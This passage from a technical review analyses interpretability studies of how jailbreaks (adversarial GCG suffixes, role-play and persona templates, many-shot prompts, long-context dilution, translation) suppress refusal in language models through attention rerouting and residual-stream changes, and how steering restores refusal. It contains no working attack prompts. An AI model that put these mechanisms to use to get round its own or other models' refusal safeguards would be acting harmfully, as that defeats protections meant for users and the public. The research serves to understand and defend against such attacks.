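The scores are identical, and the request's share is tiny in both cases. In the second case, however, the head still attends mainly to the request and still writes the full 3 units along the refusal direction. The request's share is tiny there only because the total has grown. A content of 180 is extreme, and real suffixes probably fall between the two columns. Still, a tiny share is evidence of rerouting only if the request's contribution has also shrunk in absolute terms.

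The second case might still produce a jailbreak, at least in Gemma2-2B. Gemma 2 models rescale each attention layer's output to a standard size before adding it to the residual stream. If the outputs in the table are rescaled to length 1, the refusal component is about 0.16 in both columns. Adding a large vector would then weaken the refusal signal exactly as much as taking the attention away. Llama 3 models don't rescale at this point, so the 3 units would enter the stream intact, although later layers would still read them alongside the suffix's 18. A dominance score could therefore track something that matters for refusal without showing which mechanism is responsible.

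The dominance score also doesn't show whether a suffix pushes the model towards compliance, because it measures only how much of the attention output comes from the suffix. A second harmful request appended to the first might well dominate the attention output at the template tokens, yet it would give the model even more reason to refuse. To learn which way a suffix pushes, a researcher would have to project its contribution onto the refusal direction, as the token-level methods do.

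*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) reports that suffix tokens tend to become attention sinks, tokens that draw very high attention from later ones despite carrying little meaning. Together with the shift that Arditi and colleagues saw, this makes it likely that much of the suffix's dominance comes from real changes in attention weights. It is still unclear how much, and whether the suffix simply competes better for attention or first changes the template tokens' queries.

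### Why some suffixes work on many requests

The paper's most original result links dominance to universality, which is how widely a suffix works. Across suffixes, the dominance score at layer 20 of Gemma2-2B had a correlation of 0.55 with universality. The square of that is about 0.30, so dominance at that layer statistically accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in universality. That is a lot for one number calculated without using the suffix's content or the refusal direction, though most of the variation remains unexplained.

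Layer 20 is late in a model of 26 layers, so earlier layers may have largely settled whether the model will refuse. The head that Leong and colleagues describe in layer 17 of Llama-3-8B attends to different tokens depending on whether the request is harmful, so a late shift of attention can be a result of the model's leaning towards or away from refusal as well as a cause. A suffix that had already weakened the refusal signal in the early layers might then face less competition from the request in the later ones, which would produce the same correlation.

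Interventions give better evidence that the link is causal. Strengthening suffixes' dominance made them work more widely, and a defence that weakens it at least halved attack success. These interventions don't show whether attention weights, content or both are responsible, because changing either can raise or lower a suffix's dominance.

In *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) used the residual stream to study what predicts transfer, which is a suffix's success on requests and models it was not optimised for. Success correlated strongly with how much the request activates the refusal direction without any suffix, and with how far the suffix pushes the model away from that direction. It also correlated with the size of the shift the suffix causes in directions unrelated to refusal.

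The first of these is a property of the request, which helps explain why no single property of a suffix could predict its success perfectly. Some requests start out closer to being answered than others, and a weak suffix may be enough for them. The third factor, shifts in unrelated directions, should make no difference if only refusal matters. Its effect may be connected to the dominance results, since we would expect it if a suffix can overwhelm the refusal signal as well as oppose it. Other explanations are possible. For example, a suffix might also need to move the model towards some representation of an ordinary, answerable task.

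Taken together, the quantities that Ball and colleagues measured suggest a way to tell rerouting from changed content without examining individual heads. If rerouting cuts the heads' attention to the request to 30% of its former level, the request's contribution also falls to 30%, so a strongly refused request loses more than a weakly refused one. Content that the suffix writes against refusal instead subtracts about the same amount from every request.

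Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three requests produce refusal signals of 2, 4 and 6, and that the model complies whenever the signal falls below 1.5.

| Signal without the suffix | After rerouting to 30% | After subtracting 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Both suffixes get the model to answer the first two requests and fail on the third, so they look equally universal, but they weaken the original signal differently. Rerouting reduces it by 1.4, 2.8 and 4.2, with larger reductions for stronger signals, while the other suffix reduces it by 2.8 every time. A plot of the reduction against the original signal would slope upwards for rerouting and stay flat for the other suffix.

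The pattern would be less clear in real models. A suffix may take more attention from some requests than from others, and MLP layers and rescaling would bend the lines. Swamping would be especially hard to tell apart from rerouting, since it also shrinks the signal by a factor. But a flat line would be hard to reconcile with the idea that suffixes work mainly by drawing attention away from the request. A data set like Ben-Tov and colleagues', with hundreds of requests for each of 1,200 suffixes, would be large enough to look for a flat line.

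## Attention to the request under templates, long contexts and long reasoning

Optimised suffixes are a special case because they come after the request and so can't change how the model represents it. If jailbreaks in general work by drawing attention away from the harmful words, role-play templates and many-shot prompts should cause the same drop in attention. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) argue in *Attention Slipping* that they do, and call the drop universal.

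### The attention rate

Their measurement uses only attention weights. For each head, they add up the weights that the last token of the prompt gives to the tokens of the request:

*p* = Σ *a*(*n*, *j*), summed over every token *j* of the request

Here *n* is the position from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. They calculate *p* for the request alone and again with the jailbreak in place, then divide:

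attention rate = (*p* with the jailbreak) / (*p* without it)

At a rate of 1, the head attends to the request as much as before. At 0.3, it has withdrawn 70% of that attention.

Hu and colleagues ran GCG on Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B, using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. The attention rate fell in all four models. In Gemma2-9B, the median across all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 at the start of the suffix search to about 0.3 at the end.

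The baseline of 1 is the typical head's attention to the request alone, and any added text takes some of that attention. Adding an unoptimised suffix reduced it by about a fifth, to 0.8, and optimising the suffix removed about 60% of what remained. The suffix had the same length throughout the search, so length can account for the first drop but not the second. The experiment doesn't show how much attention a harmless, meaningful sentence of the same length would have taken.

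Templates and many-shot prompts don't usually develop from a failed version of equal length, so Hu and colleagues started with finished jailbreaks and replaced randomly chosen tokens with the placeholder "x", leaving the request unchanged. They measured the attention rate and the attack success rate with 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% and none of the jailbreak masked. They did this for GCG, many-shot prompts and AutoDAN, an automated method that writes readable templates around a request. The less of the jailbreak they masked, the more often it succeeded and the less the heads attended to the request.

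### What the masking test leaves open

Swapping tokens for placeholders keeps the prompt at about the same length, which is a strength of the test, but it also removes the text's meaning along with its power to jailbreak. Heads probably attend more to prose than to a row of x's, so replacing the placeholders with a harmless story might also lower the attention rate, without making the model comply. Hu and colleagues didn't include a harmless text for comparison.

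AutoDAN and many-shot prompts also put text before the request, so a head might attend less to the request because earlier layers now represent it differently. The attention rate would measure this drop correctly but couldn't show that a change of content caused it. The many-shot test is also limited because memory constraints restricted each prompt to eight demonstrations, while the attack relies on large numbers of them.

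Pooling the heads is also a problem, because each of Gemma2-9B's 672 heads counts equally towards the median. Suppose that most of them attend almost entirely to an attention sink and give the request 1% of their attention. If this falls to 0.3%, their attention rate is 0.3, even though they copied very little from the request to begin with. The median would still be about 0.3 even if the ten heads that carry the refusal signal kept all their attention on the request. Arditi and colleagues' plots of eight selected heads are more informative here, though they cover only one suffix in one small model.

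The test also doesn't establish that attention to the request affects attack success, because the researchers change both by varying how much of the jailbreak text survives. Two existing defences that Hu and colleagues examined have the same problem. Both raised attention to the request and lowered attack success, but they perturb the prompt, which also damages the jailbreak. To isolate the effect of attention, a researcher would have to change the attention weights without changing the text, as Hu and colleagues' own defence, Attention Sharpening, does.

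*Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) provides more direct evidence that misplaced attention can break refusal. Misdirecting the attention of certain heads broke refusal in two of three models, whereas removing such heads had almost no effect. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that flattening the attention of important heads did more damage than shrinking their content. However, Srivastava and Panda chose their heads because they attended to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Their result therefore shows that refusal can depend on where heads attend, but not that it depends on their attention to the harmful request.

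### Why handwritten jailbreaks score lower on dominance

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes had a dominance score more than 1.5 times as high as a handwritten jailbreak's. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that all jailbreaks draw attention away from the request, since their paper, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, describes handwritten jailbreaks as strong hijackers too. But if all jailbreaks do this, it isn't obvious why GCG suffixes should score so much higher.

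The most likely explanation is that the two studies measure different things. The attention rate uses only attention weights to measure how much attention the request loses, while the dominance score multiplies the weights by content to measure how much the added text contributes.

Suppose that a head gives the bare request 0.50 of its attention. With either a handwritten jailbreak or a GCG suffix, the request's share falls to 0.15, the added text takes 0.55 and the other tokens get 0.30. The attention rate is 0.30 in both cases. Suppose also that the request and the other tokens each have a content of 4, the handwritten text 3 and the GCG suffix 8, all in the same direction. The handwritten text then supplies 48% of the head's output, and the GCG suffix supplies 71%.

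In this invented case, both jailbreaks reroute attention equally, and GCG stands out only because of the content its suffix adds. The real difference could have other causes. Hu and colleagues pooled every layer, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged over the upper half. The handwritten jailbreak that Ben-Tov and colleagues used was also a short instruction after the request, very different from an AutoDAN template or a series of demonstrations. Measuring both quantities on the same prompts would settle the question.

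### Dilution in long contexts

A long harmless text can draw attention away from a harmful passage even without an attack. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) studied this in guardrails, models that label text as safe or unsafe and often act as filters for a chat model. They placed harmful passages in neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. As the text grew, the average share of harmful passages that the guardrails detected fell from 76.0% to 25.1%.

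To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, they also filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage. Detection fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Length therefore lowers detection somewhat by itself, but most of the drop under dilution occurs because the harmful passage makes up less of the text.

Chen and colleagues measured attention in six of the guardrails at the token where the model makes its decision. Attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest inputs, but rose when the passage was repeated. The drop is small for a 128-fold increase in input length, which suggests that some heads still pick out the harmful words. The 5% of heads that attended most to the harmful passage supplied between 28% and 52% of the attention it received.

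Across models and lengths, lower attention was correlated with poorer detection, even after adjusting for length (a partial correlation of 0.56). Interventions suggest that some of this link is causal. Multiplying selected heads' attention to the harmful passage by eight raised detection by 6.4 percentage points, while doing so for random heads slightly lowered it. Removing the filler raised detection much more, from 47.8% to 70.2%. Lost attention in the selected heads therefore explains part of the failure, but the filler must also act through other heads or through the outputs of earlier layers.

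The same mechanism may operate in chat models, although they differ from guardrails, and a guardrail's failure to label text as harmful isn't a jailbreak. Chen and colleagues found that the attention heads that pick out harmful text in guardrails are largely the same ones that do so in the base models, and that safety fine-tuning mainly strengthens them.

The behaviour of chat models is less consistent. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks that require software tools, with up to 200,000 random tokens added after the task description. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to half that or less. Dilution alone should have lowered refusals in both models. Both also became much worse at harmless tasks, so some of the change in refusals probably reflects general confusion.

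*LongSafety* (2025) tested models on requests paired with related documents. In the Llama 3.1 models, safety declined steadily as the documents got longer, as expected if longer documents weaken safety by diluting the request. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, safety dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. For those two models, the presence of a document seems to have mattered more than its length. Neither study measured attention, so these explanations remain untested.

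### Refusal in the chain of thought

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. This text becomes part of the context, and the heads that produce the answer can attend to it. If it already contains the judgement that the request is harmful, a head can copy that judgement without attending to the request itself. Attention to the request could then fall almost to zero without weakening refusal, so the attention rate would be a poor predictor of refusal.

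Yang and colleagues measured how much refusal depends on the chain of thought and how much on the residual stream. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to reason using a larger model's outputs, and 100 harmful requests that it refused. They shifted the model's residual stream away from refusal at every token and separately varied the chain of thought.

| Residual stream | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
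|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Steered | Original | 39% |
| Steered | Removed | 70% |
| Steered | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| Unchanged | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

The steered model still refused most requests when its original chain was left in place. When Yang and colleagues stopped steering but kept the chain written under steering, the model answered almost half of the requests. Refusal therefore depends on both the text and the activations, and changing both has a much larger effect than changing either alone. The 70% figure is harder to interpret because the table has no result for removing the chain without steering, so some of the increase could come from the chain's absence. The experiment also covers only one model and doesn't measure attention.

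Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that refusal similarly depended on the chain of thought in four models. They generated several chains of thought for each prompt and several answers for each chain. Answers that followed the same chain varied much less than answers to the same prompt overall. In one distilled model, one opening sentence could lead to almost certain refusal and another with nearly the same meaning to almost certain compliance.

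Other evidence suggests that whether a model will refuse or comply is often predictable before it has written any reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained linear classifiers on the final-layer activation at the first token of the chain of thought. The classifiers distinguished eventual refusals from eventual compliance with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Once the model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, different continuations rarely led to different outcomes.

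These results are compatible. The prompt largely determines the outcome for many requests, while the reasoning chain determines it for requests the model might refuse or answer. A jailbreak could exploit either stage, and attention to the request would be most relevant at the prompt stage.

### Where the refusal signal drops

Two studies found that the refusal signal drops suddenly during long reasoning, though they found the drop at different places. If long reasoning diluted the request bit by bit, the signal should instead weaken gradually as the chain grows.

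In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier to estimate, at each token, how likely the model was to refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, this estimate rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request, levelled off, and then fell abruptly at the fixed tokens that close the chain of thought. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop shrank and the models refused more often.

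The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads whose outputs push against refusal. Silencing 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. This is evidence about the content the heads write, since the researchers measured each head's output and then removed it. They suspected that the heads were responding to something earlier in the text, but they didn't measure attention to the request. They trained their classifier on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so its score may partly reflect harmfulness.

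*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families, using refusal vectors taken from the chat models. Both kinds had broadly similar refusal signals while reading the prompt, but the reasoning models' signal fell sharply at the first generated token, where the reasoning begins. Adding the refusal direction at that token lowered the attack success rate from 49.2% to 15.0% in a 7B model and from 37.4% to 7.4% in an 8B model. This study also measured content, not attention.

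Both studies include the same two DeepSeek models, so their results need reconciling. The refusal signal may drop when reasoning starts, recover as the model considers the request, and drop again when the reasoning ends. The rise that Yin, Leong and colleagues saw during the reasoning fits this pattern. But Ri and colleagues found that the activations of refusing and complying runs were far apart at the first token, closer together in the middle and far apart again at the end. This distance measures how well the two outcomes can be told apart, and it can stay large even if the refusal signal falls in every run. Because the runs are closer together in the middle, a weak signal at that point doesn't show that the model will comply.

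Dilution can't explain a sudden drop at either boundary, because a handful of tokens hardly changes the length of the context. Rerouting could, because the boundary tokens have their own queries and may make heads attend somewhere new. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) examined attention at such a boundary. With reasoning switched off, some heads attended to the empty space between the markers where the reasoning would have gone, and the researchers intervened on those heads to test their effect on a refusal score. This links attention to refusal, but only when the model isn't reasoning.

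*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that, as harmless reasoning grew longer in Qwen3-14B, the refusal signal weakened and attention to the harmful words fell relative to the rest of the user's prompt. The paper calls this dilution, but dilution alone would reduce a head's attention to every part of the prompt by the same factor. The harmful words lost more than the rest, so either the heads' queries changed or the greater distance from the prompt affected some of its tokens more than others. A changed query would mean that the reasoning had added new content at the later tokens, which steered attention away from the request.

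## How jailbreaks change what the residual stream represents

Attention weights show which tokens a head reads from, but not what the model represents after the head writes its output. Other researchers study the residual stream directly by comparing its contents for the same request with and without a jailbreak.

### A vector for each type of jailbreak

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests and ran them on seven open chat models. For each type that worked on a model, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the instruction, in a middle layer, with and without the jailbreak. The average difference over 282 requests is that type's jailbreak vector:

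*v* = mean of (activation with the jailbreak − activation without it)

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to any one request, so the vector mostly reflects what the jailbreak changes.

In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the vectors for different types of jailbreak pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. Even the vector for GCG suffixes resembled those for role-play and other readable prompts. Activations in transformers tend to cluster in a narrow cone, which can make unrelated vectors look alike. Ball and colleagues therefore added two controls: a vector for happiness and one for translation into Italian, which did not jailbreak the models. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors than those vectors were to each other.

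They then tested whether one type's vector could counter another type. They took 20 jailbreak prompts of each type that had succeeded and subtracted a jailbreak vector from the residual stream at every token. This cut the average attack success rate to below 14% for every vector in all four models, and to below 1% in Qwen1.5 14B. Subtracting random vectors of the same length left it between 57% and 71%. Adding jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests also made models comply much more often than adding random vectors. The three Llama models resisted most of the jailbreaks, but the few types that worked on them gave similar results.

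Ball and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks share a mechanism, but their jailbreak vectors could also be similar because the jailbreaks have the same effect. Every successful jailbreak leaves the model with too little refusal signal, so every jailbreak vector should point partly away from refusal, and subtracting it should push the model back towards refusing, however the signal was lost. Jailbreak vectors therefore can't show whether a jailbreak redirected attention or changed content, since either would weaken the refusal signal at the last token in the same way.

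### Harmfulness and refusal

A model may comply because it no longer represents the request as harmful, or it may still represent the harm but not refuse. Researchers often confuse these two explanations, partly because the usual measurements mix the signals for harmfulness and refusal.

Ball and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks lower perceived harmfulness. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one, keeping most of the words, and used the average difference in activations between the two versions as a harmfulness vector. At the end of the instruction, activations were less similar to this vector for jailbroken prompts than for the same requests without a jailbreak. The drop was clear in most models but small in MPT 7B.

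A larger drop did not mean a more effective jailbreak. Asking for a poem caused one of the largest drops, yet it succeeded on only 30% to 63% of requests, depending on the model. A role-play prompt caused a fairly small drop in Qwen1.5 14B but succeeded on 96% of requests.

They also removed the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the subtraction test. The table shows the average attack success rate after each kind of subtraction. The rate before subtraction was 100%.

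| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Harmfulness component removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

In the first three models, the vectors lost much of their advantage over a random vector, so the harmfulness component accounted for a large part of their effect. In MPT 7B, it accounted for almost none of the effect, and something else in the vectors restored refusal.

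This component probably doesn't represent only harmfulness, though. Ball and colleagues validated their vector by adding it to harmless questions and checking that the models refused them, which is also the standard test for a refusal direction. They repeated the measurement with a vector averaged over all the instruction's tokens, because the last tokens may already encode the decision to refuse. The measured drop in harmfulness was then smaller in every model except MPT 7B, so part of the original drop was probably a drop in refusal.

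The same ambiguity applies to the 2023 finding that suffixes barely alter a model's representation of harmfulness, which Arditi and colleagues contrasted with their own finding. Zou, Phan and colleagues reported it in *Representation Engineering* after testing one model, Vicuna, with two types of jailbreak. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, cite the 2023 paper as finding that the model represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks.

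In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a distinct refusal direction at the template tokens that follow. Steering a model along the harmfulness direction could make it represent a harmless instruction as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing how the model represented the instruction's harmfulness. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely in place, as did fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions.

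When an attacker appends a suffix to a request, the last token of the user's message belongs to the suffix. If harmfulness can still be read from the residual stream at that token, some attention heads must have carried that information over from the request. That would rule out the simplest version of rerouting, in which every head stops attending to the harmful words, but the heads that write the refusal signal could still have stopped attending to them.

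Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, work out mathematically when harmfulness and refusal can come apart. They start with a direction *Y* in the model's final state that distinguishes refusing from answering. Tracing it back through the network gives the change to the input embeddings that would shift refusal fastest. They then remove any part of that change that would alter the harmful meaning:

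*R* = *P*(*J*ᵀ*Y*)

Here *J* describes how small changes to the input affect the final state, and *P* keeps only the changes that preserve harmful meaning. If *R* isn't zero, a small change to the input can weaken refusal while the model still represents the request as equally harmful.

Suppose a model's refusal score is 0.8 times harmfulness plus 0.6 times some feature of the prompt's style. Lowering the style feature by 5 lowers the score by 3 without changing harmfulness. Only a model whose refusals depended on harmfulness alone would be immune to this kind of attack. Chen and colleagues argue that training one would probably make the model less helpful, because the attention and MLP layers that would have to change also produce ordinary answers. In their experiments, the shift from refusing to answering under successful jailbreaks came largely from the part of *Y* that harmful meaning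 doesn't explain. However, the theory assumes that a known set of directions captures harmful meaning, and it treats inputs as continuous, although an attacker can only choose among tokens.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Averages over many prompts can hide differences between jailbreaks. Kumar and Ahuja developed LOCA, a method that takes a single successful jailbreak and searches for a small set of changes that makes the model refuse again.

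Each change patches one token along one direction. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, so most have a recognisable meaning, and the new value comes from a run in which the model refused the plain request. Trying every combination would take too long, so LOCA estimates the effect of each patch:

score(*i*, *v*) = (∇KL · *v*) × ((*h*<sub>refused</sub> − *h*<sub>jailbroken</sub>) · *v*)

KL measures how much the model's predictions for the first word of its answer differ from those in the refused run. The first factor is how quickly KL changes as the activation *h* at token *i* moves along *v*, and the second is how far the patch would move *h*. LOCA applies the patch with the lowest score, recalculates all the scores, and repeats.

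In Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA brought back the first word of the refusal with an average of six to eight patches in an early layer. At layer 7, it worked for every jailbreak tested. Two earlier methods often failed even after 20 patches. In Gemma 3 27B, LOCA became reliable only from about layer 36, where it needed around nine patches.

In Llama, LOCA mostly patched tokens in the user's message in early layers and template tokens in middle layers. This is consistent with information about the request accumulating at the final template tokens as it passes through the model.

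Kumar and Ahuja looked closely at a role-play template that had gotten Llama to explain how to acquire illegal firearms. At layer 11, two patches restored refusal. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests at the template word "assistant", and the other weakened a feature for harmless coding questions at a punctuation mark in the prompt. This jailbreak therefore seems to have suppressed a sign of harm and added a sign of an ordinary task. At layer 3, restoring refusal took five patches, and the results were harder to interpret. The last patch strengthened a feature that usually responds to harmless questions, and Kumar and Ahuja could not explain this.

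A few patches can restore refusal without showing what the jailbreak did. This is clearest for jailbreaks that use suffixes. LOCA stretches the plain request to the length of the jailbroken message by repeating its tokens. If half of that message is a suffix, the second half of the request lines up with it, and LOCA can write harmful content into suffix tokens that never held any. The model may well refuse, even though the jailbreak can't have removed that content from those tokens. Kumar and Ahuja got similar results with other ways of matching tokens, which makes the method look robust but also suggests that many different patches can restore refusal.

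They also judged success mainly by the first word of the answer. A model that starts to refuse can still go on to comply.

### Persona and answer format

Role-play jailbreaks ask the model to adopt a persona, and a persona has its own direction in the residual stream. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extracted a "compliant persona" direction by contrasting system prompts that encouraged or discouraged compliance. When they added it at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but the model actually complied in only 42% of its responses, and 56% were degenerate. In Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal rate fell from 69% to 32%.

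The persona direction is only weakly opposed to the refusal direction. Their cosine similarity was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, where exact opposites would score −1. Zhong and Li argue that persona controls whether a refusal signal affects the answer, and that this happens in late layers, after the model has computed the signal. In Llama, adding the refusal direction at layer 14 did not bring refusals back, but adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised the refusal rate to 65.5%.

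Zhong and Li's most striking result is that removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusal to 96.8%, but they had just added it at that layer, so the removal may simply have undone the steering. Removal at layer 18 failed because the persona hadn't been added yet. Layer 22 is a better test, since removing the persona there restored refusal to 86%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. The persona component was therefore still suppressing refusal two layers after it was added. Because Zhong and Li chose where to add it, the experiment can't show where a persona takes effect when it comes from a role-play prompt.

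Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested real persona jailbreaks. One succeeded on 97% of harmful prompts against Mistral-7B. Strengthening the refusal direction lowered this to 77%, and removing the direction the persona prompt had added lowered it only to 96%. Doing both lowered it to 5%. This is good evidence that the jailbreak did more than weaken refusal, since strengthening the refusal direction alone was not enough to stop it.

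The same study also shows that a direction can depend heavily on where researchers measure it. The persona and refusal directions were almost perpendicular at the output of the attention layers, with a cosine of −0.02, but their cosine in the accumulated residual stream was +0.76. The higher value is hard to reconcile with Ball and colleagues' finding that jailbreak vectors mostly point away from harmfulness, though the two studies used different models and layers.

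A prompt can also suppress refusal without a persona. Epifantsev and colleagues traced their multiple-choice effect to the instruction to reply with only a letter. For questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refuses in open form, adding this instruction cut the probability of a refusal's first word from about 0.5 to 0.05. Only describing the question as multiple choice left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Three wordings of the instruction worked equally well.

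They suggest that choosing a letter competes with refusing. To test this, they disabled the ten attention heads that contribute most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal's first word rose from less than 0.01 to 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. Refusal did not return in Qwen3-8B.

Competition between these heads and refusal can't be the whole explanation. The heads are in the last quarter of the model, from about layer 24, but the refusal signal is already weak at layer 11. The instruction must also act much earlier, either on what the model writes or on where its heads attend, and this experiment doesn't test that stage. Probabilities also have to sum to one, so any probability the letter lost had to go to other words. The random heads don't control for this, because disabling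 them barely lowered the letter's probability.

### More than one refusal direction

Most of these studies measure refusal along a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of prompt, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions and tasks the model cannot do. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Each direction came from only 32 prompts of each class, so sampling noise probably accounts for some of the difference. But the directions also formed sensible groups, with safety refusals separate from refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

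Despite these differences, adding any of the directions had almost the same effect. The model refused more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts, in similar proportions, but the style of its refusals varied. Removing the safety direction, by contrast, made safety refusals rare, but models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the non-safety categories. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found a core of features common to all kinds of refusal, along with others specific to a topic or style.

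This weakens the case for a shared jailbreak mechanism. If many directions can push a model to refuse, one jailbreak's vector could counter another jailbreak even if the two suppressed different features. For the same reason, a low reading on one refusal direction doesn't prove that a jailbreak has removed every signal that could lead to refusal. A direction computed from requests for weapons, for instance, might miss a signal that matters for requests for medical advice.

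### Requests in other languages and scripts

An encoded or translated request may never produce a harmfulness signal. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) looked for this signal in translated requests. The researchers paired 385 harmful requests with harmless versions of the same structure and length, produced them in 18 languages, and tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate under plain translation was about 8% in high-resource languages such as English and Spanish, and over 70% in languages with much less training data.

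For each language, Ifebi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests using the residual stream at the last template token, before the model had written anything. The classifiers reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 in all but the lowest-resource languages, even where models often complied with harmful requests. In these cases, the residual stream contained information about the harm but didn't point far enough along the refusal direction, which the researchers had taken from English prompts. For Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers fell close to chance in the late layers.

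The model usually seems to form the concept of harm, except in languages it handles badly. Both parts of this conclusion need some caution. A classifier trained separately for each language might detect individual words rather than a concept of harm that the rest of the model can use. Ifebi and colleagues also counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, so a model that misunderstood a Yoruba request and wrote something irrelevant would count as jailbroken. The languages where the concept is hardest to find are therefore also those where it is least certain that a jailbreak took place.

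Changing the script had a different effect. Korean requests written in Latin letters succeeded 99% of the time on Llama, but transliterated Yoruba requests almost never did on the other two models. Ifebi and colleagues attribute the successes to the harmfulness representation collapsing before it reaches the refusal mechanism.

How ciphers affect the residual stream remains an open question. Ifebi and colleagues didn't include any, and Ball and colleagues drew most of their jailbreaks from a collection with two encodings but left those two out. A model might decode a cipher only as it writes its answer. A measurement at the last template token would then miss the harmful meaning, which would first appear at the answer's tokens.

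### A model without attention

If jailbreaks depended on attention weights, they should fail on a model that has none, such as Falcon-Mamba-7B. It is a state-space model, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary, called the state, from each token to the next.

Bosco and Srinivasan found that Falcon-Mamba's refusals work much as they do in transformers. Removing the model's refusal direction raised the share of plain harmful prompts it answered from 10.5% to 41.5%. They also rotated Llama-3.1-8B's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba's activation space. Removing that direction raised the share to 44%. When they instead removed a random direction rotated the same way, the share was 9%.

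Adversarial suffixes optimised for Falcon-Mamba succeeded on 22 of 100 harmful prompts, or 15 according to a second judge. The model had answered 10.5% of a separate set of 200 harmful prompts without any attack, so the suffixes may account for only about half of the 22 successes. One part of the paper's appendix reports this attack in detail, but another implies that it was never run on this model. The evidence is much firmer for readable jailbreaks, where three kinds of template succeeded on between 81.5% and 98% of prompts.

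A model can therefore be jailbroken without an attention matrix. This doesn't show that jailbreaks on transformers leave attention alone, and it doesn't show that jailbreaks on Falcon-Mamba work purely by changing content. The model has its own way of choosing which tokens to draw on, called a selective scan. At each token *t*, it updates the state *h* and produces an output *y*:

*h*(*t*) = exp(Δ(*t*)*A*) · *h*(*t* − 1) + Δ(*t*)*B*(*t*) · *x*(*t*)

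*y*(*t*) = *C*(*t*) · *h*(*t*) + *D* · *x*(*t*)

The matrices *A* and *D* are fixed after training, but the model computes Δ, *B* and *C* afresh from each token's input. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives the output at the last token, *n*, as a sum over all the tokens so far:

*y*(*n*) = Σ *C*(*n*) · exp(*A* · (Δ(*j*+1) + … + Δ(*n*))) · Δ(*j*)*B*(*j*) · *x*(*j*) + *D* · *x*(*n*), summed over every *j* ≤ *n*

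Everything in front of *x*(*j*) in the sum acts as a weight on token *j*. *C*(*n*) is like a query because it depends on token *n*, where the state is read. Δ(*j*)*B*(*j*) resembles a key because it sets how token *j* enters the state. Unlike attention weights, these weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one.

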